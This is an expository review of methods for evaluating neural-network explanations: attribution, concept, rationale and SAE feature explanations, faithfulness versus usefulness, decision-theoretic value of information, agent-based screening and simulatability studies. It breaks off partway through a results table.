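# Measuring whether explanations of neural networks help people, and whether the measures carry over between tasks

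## Explanations, what people use them for, and three ways to evaluate them

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numbers, often billions of them, that a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes out its rules, and a person can learn almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer by reading the numbers. Researchers have therefore built many methods for producing explanations. In this field, an explanation is anything beyond the model's input and output that somebody shows a person to convey why the model behaves as it does. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of these methods. They named 40 different methods, and 44.1% of respondents said they had not known how to check whether an explanation was good.

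### One classifier and four kinds of explanation

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a flawed classifier, which makes its behavior easy to reason about. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using just 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose. Someone who saw only its predictions on typical photos could easily think it had learned features of the animals.

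An attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it influenced the output. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, divides the photo into patches, covers different combinations of them, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each patch's weight in that model is its score. LIME picked out the snow in a photo of a husky that the classifier had called a wolf. Other attribution methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes.

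If the software covers a patch of snow with the patch's own average color, the off-white result still looks like snow. *LIMEtree* (2020) reports that covering patches of a husky photo in black instead produced a different explanation, which casts some doubt on how important the snow in that picture was.

A concept explanation describes the model's computation through ideas that people already have, such as "snow" or "stripes". The best-known method is TCAV, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To ask about snow, an analyst collects photos of snow and a set of random photos, runs both through the network, and records the activations (the numbers that one layer of the network produces) for each photo. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept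 vector v. For any wolf photo x, the sensitivity to snow is then

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the photo's activations and h for the function that turns activations into the score for "wolf". S(x) is positive if nudging the activations toward "snow" raises the wolf score. The TCAV score is the fraction of wolf photos for which that happens. Since any set of photos yields some vector, even a meaningless one, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photos, and keep the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

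A TCAV result covers a whole class, while an attribution map covers one picture, but TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought to collect photos of. Other methods find the concepts automatically. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) applied one to a network that distinguishes Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, and the relevant concepts included grass and the tops of human heads. Pasting a person into sixty photos lowered the average husky score from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the malamute score, while pasting in a blank patch lowered it only to 0.342.

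A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language, such as "This is a wolf, because it has a long muzzle and pale eyes." Often the model itself writes the rationale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates systems that answer first and explain afterwards from systems that write the explanation first and draw the answer from it. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before answering, also serves as an explanation, although researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers.

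The most recent kind of explanation describes a network's internal features. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that represents the first network's activations using a few features from a large set. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature and writes a short label for it, such as "snow-covered ground". The label might be accurate even if the feature plays no part in the answer "wolf". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many of the features SAEs extract may have no causal role or may be illusory.

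### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

The rationale about the muzzle and pale eyes would satisfy most readers, but it is wrong for the classifier that relies on snow. It has plausibility, which is how convincing or reasonable an explanation looks to a person, but lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two. They point to systems that learn to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. This training makes the text resemble what a person would say, but doesn't guarantee that it reflects the model's reasons. The worst case may be a judge believing such an explanation when it accompanies a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

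An attribution map that highlights the snow and ignores the animal has the reverse problem, because it is faithful but looks wrong. Anyone who scores explanations by how sensible they look will penalize it for accurately reflecting a bad model. Wang and Wang (2022) demonstrated this in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, using a linear model that reads handwritten digits and is simple enough for its true attributions to be known exactly. They scored those attributions with the Pointing Game, a metric that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. Then they changed the model's weights so that the top-left corner pixel added the same large amount to the score of every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51% because the ranking of the digits didn't change. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0, though the attributions were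 exact both times.

A pixel that raises every digit's score equally does not seem to explain why the model chose a 7 over a 1. A claim that an explanation is "faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the explanation is faithful to the size of each digit's score or to the choice between digits.

Usefulness, which Sun and many others call utility, is how much an explanation improves a person's measured performance on a stated task. A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case of giving someone all of a classifier's parameters as the explanation, which is entirely faithful but far too complex for anyone to understand.

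An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. But users will trust the highlighted words more because they look better than highlighted punctuation, so they will accept more correct answers, reject more wrong ones and do better at their task. So good user performance is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

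Usefulness also depends on who is asking. Some explanations show which change to a person's data would have altered the decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that these can be perfectly faithful and still useless if the change is to the person's age or race. A loan applicant can't act on "you would have been approved if you were younger", but that explanation would be very useful to an auditor looking for age discrimination.

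### What people do with explanations

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers with human experiments and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned one of three things: what the model will answer, what the right answer is, or where the two differ. Explanations can be used to work out each of these, and people who can modify the model have a fourth use for them, which is deciding what to do about the differences.

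People may want to use an explanation to predict a model's outputs. The explanation succeeds if people who saw it guess the outputs on new inputs more accurately than people who saw no explanation, whether or not those outputs are correct. For example, if a model labels huskies in snow as wolves, the correct guess for a photo of a husky in snow is "wolf".

More often, people want to use the model's advice to make a decision. The correct response to the same photo is then "husky", and success means that the person makes more correct decisions than they would alone, and ideally more than the model would alone. To do this, they must accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and an explanation that only makes the model look competent can increase it. Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to argue that an explanation derived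 from the model can teach people about the model, but cannot improve their understanding of the right answers or of the model's errors without some assumption about what they already know about the task. For example, the highlighted snow is informative because the viewer knows that snow does not make an animal a wolf.

A developer or auditor wants to find the model's faults. Success means naming the real fault and not reporting faults that do not exist. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the wolf-and-husky predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The study had no comparison group that saw the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look.

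Finally, people want to change the model's behavior. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations of a text classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and asked them which words the classifier should stop using. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier, and passed the new versions to new workers for two more rounds. They measured success by accuracy on a separate collection of web pages that the workers never saw, and it improved on average. The choice of test data mattered a great deal. A version that the researchers had cleaned by hand scored higher than the flawed classifier the workers started from on the web pages (69.0% versus 57.3%), but lower on the original test set (88.6% versus 94.0%).

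People who find a fault in a model may still be unable to fix it. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may not be able to control a behavior reliably even after they have located the mechanism behind it and confirmed its causal role. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which steering a model through SAE features did worse than simpler methods.

These four uses don't include trust, although 58.8% of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues named it as a goal, more than the 52.9% who named debugging. More trust is good only if the model deserves it, so explanations can work even when trust falls sharply, as it did in the snow experiment.

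### Three levels of evaluation

The usual terms for evaluating explanations come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users on the real task, or on a shortened version of it. For example, researchers can check whether students who get homework hints from a system do better on a later test, or have doctors diagnose patients using a diagnostic model's explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human expert would have helped.

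Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a proxy task, a simplified version of the one they really face, so that researchers can recruit laypeople cheaply. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three such tasks. In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change in the input to alter it. These tasks measure different properties. A forced choice between two wolf explanations mostly measures plausibility, and as Colin and colleagues point out, liking an explanation does not make someone better at predicting the model's output.

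Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses, or how far the wolf score drops after hiding the patches that an attribution ranks highest. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or the property in question. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

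Researchers mostly use functionally-grounded evaluation, which needs no human participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed list of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is wide. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise says that most evaluations of attributions are functionally-grounded and that application-grounded ones are rare. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) finds that human evaluation is less common in research on networks' internal features than in neighboring fields.

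### A table of tasks and methods

This matters mainly if the three levels disagree. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not assume that they agree, and proposed a way to find out. Their proposal uses a table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell records how well people perform that task with that method. Their example of a cell is how well a decision tree of depth less than four helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

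With enough cells filled in, one could look for structure using matrix factorization, which online shops use to recommend items. It assigns a short list of numbers uᵢ to each task and vⱼ to each method, chosen so that the dot product uᵢ · vⱼ comes close to the measured value in row i and column j. The dot products also predict the empty cells, including how a known method would do on a task similar to those already in the table.

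The table lets researchers measure transfer, which means that a metric, or a ranking of explanation methods, holds on a task other than the one where it was tested. If one positive number per task and one number per method were enough to reproduce the whole table, every row would rank the methods in the same order. If the table needs two or more numbers for each task and method, the order can change from row to row. An automatic metric that gives each method a single overall score produces only one ranking, so it cannot match two rows that rank the methods differently.

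Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed at what the hidden numbers might represent. Tasks might differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the model's general behavior, in how much time and expertise the user has, and in which part of the problem nobody has specified. Methods might differ in the units they use (raw pixels or meaningful concepts), in how many units they show at once, and in how they combine them. They acknowledged that filling the table would take a lot of work, since each cell needs its own experiment in a real application, and suggested first testing the guesses on simplified tasks with laypeople.

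Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still complain that researchers often optimize metrics such as faithfulness without checking whether they correlate with performance in any application. They recommend, much as the original proposal did, treating the usefulness of a property such as sparsity or stability as a hypothesis and testing it separately for each task.

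## Stating the task and working out how much an explanation could help

To test whether an explanation is useful for a task, researchers must first say exactly what the task is, and many don't. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, argued that many experiments that rank explanation methods are not very informative because they define the decision too loosely. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a stricter approach (revised in 2026) based on statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. They treat an explanation as information and measure its value by how much it improves decisions on a stated task.

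### Writing down the decision

An evaluator has to specify the actions a person can choose between, the possible states of the world (the person doesn't know which is true), and a payoff for each combination of action and state. The evaluator must also list the information the person has before acting, which decision theorists call the signal, and estimate how often each signal occurs with each state, for instance from a dataset with known answers.

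Trying to write a goal down can show that it is vague. Suppose an auditor wants to detect whether a developer trained a language model on toxic text. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*, Hullman defines one version of this task. The state is whether the training data included toxic comments, the auditor either flags the model or doesn't, and a correct answer scores 1. The signal is a prompt, the model's continuation, and descriptions of the top SAE features. But the state could instead be whether a fix based on those features makes the model less toxic on new tests. An explanation might help a lot with detection and not at all with repair, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

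Some decisions do not fit this form. Hullman and colleagues accept that past data may be a poor guide to whether an unusual start-up will succeed, and that it is sometimes unclear what the payoffs should be.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose that 30% of patients have a disease, and a physician must decide whether to do a biopsy. In the revised version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues give this decision simple payoffs: a biopsy pays 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping the biopsy pays a fixed amount either way. Let that amount be 0.5. (The probabilities in this example are made up.)

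If the physician knows nothing about the individual patient, a biopsy pays 0.3 on average, so it is better to skip it and get 0.5. Now add a signal that is positive for 30% of patients, of whom 80% have the disease. Among the other 70% of patients, the probability of disease is (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.7, or about 0.09. The best policy is to do a biopsy only after a positive signal, which pays

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

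The signal is therefore worth 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09 per patient. A perfect test would be worth 0.15.

The general definition uses an ideal reasoner, who knows all the true probabilities, updates on the signal correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. For a signal V, this reasoner's average payoff is

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

where v is a value of the signal, s a state, a an action and u the payoff. Without any signal, the reasoner must choose one action for every case and gets R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s). The value of information is R(V) − R(∅). It can't be negative because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, the decision-maker can always ignore the signal. Real people can do worse with a signal than without it, since they may misread it.

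If skipping the biopsy has a payoff of 0.85, the same signal has no value because it never changes the best action. Even after a positive result, a biopsy has an average payoff of only 0.8, so the physician should skip it for everyone. The signal still predicts the disease equally well, allowing a correct diagnosis for 88% of patients, compared with 70% for calling everyone healthy. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) draws the same distinction for human judgment, examining whether what people know beyond an algorithm would change the best action, not just whether it improves predictions.

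A study can produce misleading results if participants and researchers use different payoffs. Suppose researchers ask participants to diagnose as accurately as possible, then score them with the payoff of 0.85 for skipping the biopsy. A participant who follows the instructions will do a biopsy after every positive signal and earn 0.835 on average, which is less than the 0.85 for ignoring the signal. The researchers would conclude that the signal did harm. Hullman reports that researchers commonly give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyze the results with another. At minimum, participants need to know the possible actions and states, the scoring rule, and how common each state is.

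When nobody knows the right payoffs, Hullman and colleagues suggest calculating the value of information at every possible threshold (the probability of disease at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile) and reporting the lowest result. For the biopsy signal, the lowest result would be zero, because at some thresholds, such as 0.85, the signal never changes the decision. It would also be zero for any other signal that always leaves some doubt, so the lowest result is informative only if the evaluator first narrows the thresholds to a plausible range.

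### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner

Suppose the physician sees a patient's data X, a model's prediction Ŷ, and an explanation Z that software computes from those two. Hullman and colleagues prove that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

so the explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the data and the prediction. Any policy that uses the explanation has an equivalent that doesn't, because the reasoner can work out what the explanation would have been and act on that. Their formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a signal computed from another signal can't be worth more than the original, whatever the payoffs are. The prediction is itself computed from the patient's data, so it adds nothing either.

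A physician can't work out everything that a chest scan implies about a disease, so an explanation computed from the scan can help. If it improves the physician's decisions, it must be making up for some way in which the physician falls short of making ideal use of the scan.

Hullman and colleagues describe two such shortfalls. First, people may get only a blurred version of the information in the data, and an explanation can make the relevant part easier to extract. Second, people may have the right beliefs but choose badly for lack of time or mental effort. An explanation can then help them judge whether to accept the model's prediction, for example by letting them compare the highlighted features with what they know. People who know nothing about the task benefit only if the explanation directly contains information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.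 Hullman and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes a new explanation method to include a model of how people will use it.

The proof assumes that the physician sees all of the model's input and that the explanation depends only on that input and the prediction. If the model uses blood tests that the physician never sees, an explanation that mentions them gives the physician new information. The second assumption is reasonable when the unknown state is a patient's disease, but in an audit the unknown state may be which of two models produced a text. Two models can produce the same reply while their internal activations differ, so an explanation computed from the activations could give even an ideal auditor information that the prompt and reply don't.

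### Theoretical, human-complementary and behavioral value

Hullman and colleagues define three quantities for an evaluator to estimate.

The theoretical value is R(X) − R(∅), the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from the data about each case. It doesn't depend on the explanation method, so it is a check on the task and can't show which method is best. If even perfect use of the data barely improves on treating every case alike, a user study on that task would waste money.

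The human-complementary value is R(H, X) − R(H), where H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures how much the data could add to what those decisions already reflect. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defined the more general measure it is based on, which can also measure how much human judgments add to a model's predictions.

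The behavioral value is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it. Researchers estimate it with a controlled experiment. Unlike the other two values, it can be negative.

In the biopsy example, if the signal captures everything the patient's data can reveal, the theoretical value is 0.09. For a physician who already does a biopsy after every positive signal, and only then, the human-complementary value is zero because there is nothing left to gain. For a physician who never does biopsies, it is the full 0.09. If an explanation leads this second physician to do a biopsy on half of the patients with positive signals, the average payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.545, so the behavioral value is 0.045, half of the possible gain. If it leads the physician to do a biopsy on everyone, the payoff falls to 0.30 and the behavioral value is −0.20.

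The behavioral value can also exceed the theoretical value. A physician who used to biopsy everyone and learns from the explanation to follow the signal improves from 0.30 to 0.59. That gain of 0.29 is more than three times the theoretical value, because the physician started worse than someone who knew only how common the disease was. A large improvement in a user study may therefore mean only that participants began with a poor strategy.

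Hullman and colleagues also worked through an example with real data, estimating house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material would reduce an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already had people's own price estimates, knowing these features would reduce the error by only 9 points, because the estimates contained much of the same information.

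This calculation assumes that people's decisions reflect everything they know. That is more plausible when the decision is a price than when it is a yes-or-no choice. A physician's yes-or-no choice can leave out much of what the physician noticed, which can make the human-complementary value look too high.

### Applying the framework to existing studies

Hullman and colleagues reanalyzed two human studies in these terms. In one, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the reanalysis, the action is to flag a review or not, and the payoff is 1 for a correct decision. One kind of explanation highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, another highlighted ten random words as a control, and a third showed two similar reviews, one with the same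 predicted label and one with the opposite label. Lai and Tan's dataset did not include the explanations shown to participants, so Hullman and colleagues regenerated them from the original instructions.

The other reanalysis uses a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The explanations highlighted words chosen by an expert or by one of three automatic methods, and the payoff was again 1 for a correct answer.

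Calculating all three values for such studies can show why explanations barely helped people. If the theoretical value was small, the task left little room for improvement. If the human-complementary value was large, people failed to extract information they could have used.

These ceilings are hard to estimate because every review in a dataset is unique, so a reasoner who has seen the dataset could memorize the right answer for each text and score 100%. Hullman and colleagues prevent this by grouping similar texts and telling the reasoner only which group a text belongs to. They estimate the probabilities on half of the data. Among the groupings whose payoff falls by less than 0.01 on the other half, they choose the one with the highest payoff. People in the original studies read whole reviews, so they saw more than the ideal reasoner does and, as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge, could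 in principle beat the ceiling. A low estimated ceiling may partly reflect crude grouping.

Their alignment audit applies the framework to SAE features. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then randomly assigned one of the two to each test prompt. The auditor saw the prompt and the model's output, and had to decide whether the model was toxic. They compared five types of explanation, which described between one and five of the most important SAE features.

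No people took part in this audit. A language model, Qwen3-14B, both wrote the feature descriptions and acted as the auditor, so the audit can only measure how the explanations affect Qwen3-14B. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt with SAE features also begins with a statement that Qwen3-14B is a security analyst, and the prompt without them doesn't. A difference in accuracy could come from that statement instead of the features. Qwen3-14B also has to judge whether the audited model is "toxic/harmful", but the scoring depends on which data that model was trained on, and a model trained on toxic comments might still write a harmless reply.

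### Screening explanations with trained agents

The theoretical value can't help researchers choose between explanation methods, and testing every method on people is expensive. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a cheaper way to screen them, called SimEvals. Researchers collect examples of exactly what participants would see, such as a person's data with an explanation, and pair each with the correct answer to the study's question. They train a small machine learning model, the agent, to give that answer, and test it on new examples. They repeat this for each kind of explanation and for a version without explanations. If the agent does much better with one explanation than with the others, that explanation is a good candidate for a user study.

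Most of these explanations would not help an ideal reasoner, but the agent, like people, has to learn from a limited number of examples, so an explanation can help it by making a pattern easier to learn.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. In forward simulation, participants predicted a model's output for individuals described in census data. The human results for this task came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw a furniture item's height, length and predicted price, and said whether making it longer would raise that price. Each item had its own pricing model, so nobody could succeed by memorizing a single rule. In the last task, participants judged whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which some high earners' ages were recorded as the average age. For each of the last two tasks, the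 researchers recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 per condition, who practiced on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

Besides LIME, the explanations included SHAP, which gives each input feature a score so that the scores add up to the prediction, and Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to produce the prediction. Others came from a generalized additive model (GAM), which is easier to interpret because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

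| Task | Explanation | Agent accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual simulation | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detecting the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
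| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For all three tasks, the agents identified the explanations that helped people most. They also correctly showed that the best choice depends on the task. LIME did far better than SHAP for counterfactual simulation and far worse for detecting the fault.

Small differences between agents were a poor guide to how people would do. In counterfactual simulation, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. The order was reversed for people, although none of those differences was statistically significant. Agents' absolute scores don't carry over to people either. With LIME, agents detected the data fault 75.9% of the time, but people did no better than chance.

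The forward simulation result also shows how an explanation can do well through leakage, that is, by giving away the answer without conveying how the model works. The LIME display in Hase and Bansal's study included the prediction of LIME's own linear approximation, which is close to the answer. When Chen, Johnson and colleagues removed this prediction and the other extra numbers, leaving only the feature weights, the agent's accuracy after 16 training examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% for Anchors. Weights alone overtook Anchors only when the agent had 1,000 examples, far more than any participant would study. SHAP scores have a similar problem, since adding them up gives the prediction.

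SimEvals can also suggest that an explanation isn't worth testing with people. On a task where the agent had to detect mislabeled training data in a classifier of dog breeds, it scored over 95% when given the photo and the classifier's prediction, but only 50% to 65% when given the photo and an attribution map. An earlier human study also found that people relied on the predictions and not the maps. But a poor result is weaker evidence on tasks that people learn better than machines do, because people might see something useful in an explanation that the agent did not use.

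A good result shows only that the material contains information from which this kind of agent can learn the answer. It isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful, because an agent could easily learn to spot wrong predictions from the random punctuation highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. It also doesn't show that people can cope with the explanation's complexity. In pilot studies of the furniture task, participants struggled when items had three or more features, so the researchers cut the number to two. Agents and people therefore agreed partly because the researchers had simplified the task until people could do it.

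The wording of the instructions also matters. An early version said that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants wrongly inferred that if length had a positive score, a longer item would cost more, and they kept using this rule instead of learning from the feedback. The researchers shortened the instructions after reading participants' descriptions of their strategies. Tests with the agents hadn't revealed the problem because the agents never read the instructions.

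## Testing whether people can predict the model

Researchers can use trained agents to choose which explanations to test, but only a study with people can show whether an explanation helps people. If the goal is to help people predict the model, researchers can run a simulatability test, which compares how often people correctly guess its outputs with and without explanations.

### How to run the test

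Suppose researchers want to know whether attribution maps help people predict the outputs of the classifier that mistakes huskies in snow for wolves. They randomly divide participants into three groups. During training, everyone sees the same photos with the classifier's predictions. The first group also sees attribution maps. The second sees no explanations, so the researchers can measure how much people learn from the predictions alone. The third sees uninformative maps, in case having something extra to look at makes people pay more attention. For the third group, Colin and colleagues used maps that mark whatever stands out visually in a picture and don't depend on the classifier.

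During the test, everyone predicts the classifier's output on new photos, without any explanations. The classifier should be wrong on half of these photos. Colin and colleagues ran three rounds, each with five training photos followed by seven test photos, and had about 30 people in each group. If the explanation describes the whole model rather than single predictions, participants can read it before training starts, as in the version of the test that *ConSim* (2025) uses for concept explanations.

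In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking people which edit would change the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the edits themselves because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than participants' own edits. The explanation can stay visible while participants predict, because it concerns the original input, whose output they have already seen.

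People who see uninformative maps may do worse than people who see no explanation. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested several concept explanations with 465 participants. On a wolf-and-husky task, participants shown uninformative maps averaged 63.0% over three rounds, compared with 68.2% for those shown no explanations. If people scored 68% with a new method, it would therefore look helpful compared with uninformative maps, even though it would be no better than giving no explanation.

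### Three versions of the score

Let A₁ be people's accuracy with explanations and A₀ their accuracy without. The simplest score is the difference, A₁ − A₀. Colin and colleagues use the ratio, A₁ / A₀, and call it Utility. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the difference by the largest improvement possible:

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

They proposed this normalized gain for tests in which language models make the predictions, but it works the same way for people.

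The three scores rank methods identically when every method has the same baseline A₀, but they can rank them differently when the baselines differ, for instance because the methods come from different studies. Methods A and B in the table are made up. The other rows use Geng and colleagues' results for their own method, VisionLogic, averaged over the three rounds.

| | Without | With | Difference | Ratio | Normalized gain |
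|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Method B | 80% | 92% | 12 points | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| VisionLogic, wolves and huskies | 68.2% | 85.3% | 17.1 points | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| VisionLogic, otters and beavers | 89.0% | 98.1% | 9.2 points | 1.10 | 0.83 |

Method B does better when scored by the difference, but method A does better when scored by the ratio. VisionLogic seems to help more with wolves and huskies than with otters and beavers by both of these scores, but less by the normalized gain.

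The ratio of A₁ to A₀ can't exceed 1 / A₀, which is only 1.12 for the otters and beavers, so it favors studies where baseline accuracy is low. The normalized gain avoids this but is sensitive to small errors when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 95%, an error of one point in measuring A₁ changes the gain by 0.20. The safest practice is to publish both A₁ and A₀, so that readers can calculate any of the scores.

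The baseline also depends on the model. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model to behave more consistently with the rules it stated. Other models then predicted its behavior more accurately without seeing those rules (78.5%, up from 73.0%), which lowered the normalized gain. A lower gain can therefore mean that the model has become easier to predict without an explanation, so an explanation has less room to help.

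### How weaker designs mislead

Showing people an explanation of each test photo may reveal the classifier's answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme form of this leakage, in which a system learns to "explain" every positive example with a period and every negative one with a comma. People would soon predict its outputs perfectly but learn nothing else about it. Ordinary rationales can also leak the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human-written ones reveal the label about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. Leakage does no harm during training, when participants see the outputs anyway, so explanations only need to be hidden during the test. However, the test then partly measures memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned, and Colin and colleagues addressed this by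 letting people look back at the training photos.

Testing the same people first without explanations and then with them requires fewer participants, because researchers can compare each person's two results. But people may improve through practice or from seeing the examples again, and researchers would wrongly attribute that improvement to the explanations. Fatigue could make the explanations seem less helpful than they are. Colin and colleagues therefore put each person in only one group, which also lets researchers test a new method later and compare it with the old results.

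Participants may also answer the question themselves instead of predicting the model. If the classifier is right about 90% of the photos, someone who can tell wolves from huskies will score 90% while ignoring the classifier. An explanation could raise scores just by helping people recognize the animal. When the classifier is wrong on half of the photos, labeling the animals correctly scores 50%, the same as guessing. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classifiers, reports separately how often participants picked the model's answer and how often they picked the true species. Clear instructions also help. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants to predict what a "robot" would answer and not to give their own opinion.

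Balancing the photos this way means the test contains far more errors than people would meet in normal use. Hase and Bansal's movie review classifier was right about 81% of the time, but only half the time in their test. The score is a better measure of whether people can anticipate errors than of how often they would predict the classifier correctly in practice.

If people can already predict the model well, an explanation can improve their accuracy only a little. Geng and colleagues found that VisionLogic did significantly better on otters and beavers than two rival methods, but reported no significant advantage over showing no explanation, where accuracy was already 89%. Many participants scored close to 100%, so the researchers had to use rank-based statistical tests instead of the usual ones.

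The choice of test questions can create such a ceiling. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that followed up on a question it had already answered. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how the researchers generated the follow-ups. When a follow-up nearly repeated the original question, people assumed the answer would stay the same and were usually right. Piloting the questions without explanations would reveal the ceiling before the main study.

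### Hase and Bansal's test of five methods

Hase and Bansal used text and tabular data. The text classifier judged whether excerpts from movie reviews were positive, and the tabular classifier used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested LIME, Anchors and three methods of their own. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that would flip the prediction. Prototype shows the stored example most similar to the input and which words or columns mattered for the match. Prototype is a separate network that explains its own predictions, so comparing it with the other methods also compares two models. Composite combines the other four methods.

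The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten returned for a second session with a new method and dataset. After exclusions, Hase and Bansal had 2,166 answers from 39 sessions.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the model's prediction for the original input. Half of the edits changed the model's prediction.

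The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The columns for text and tabular data combine both tests, and the columns for the tests combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
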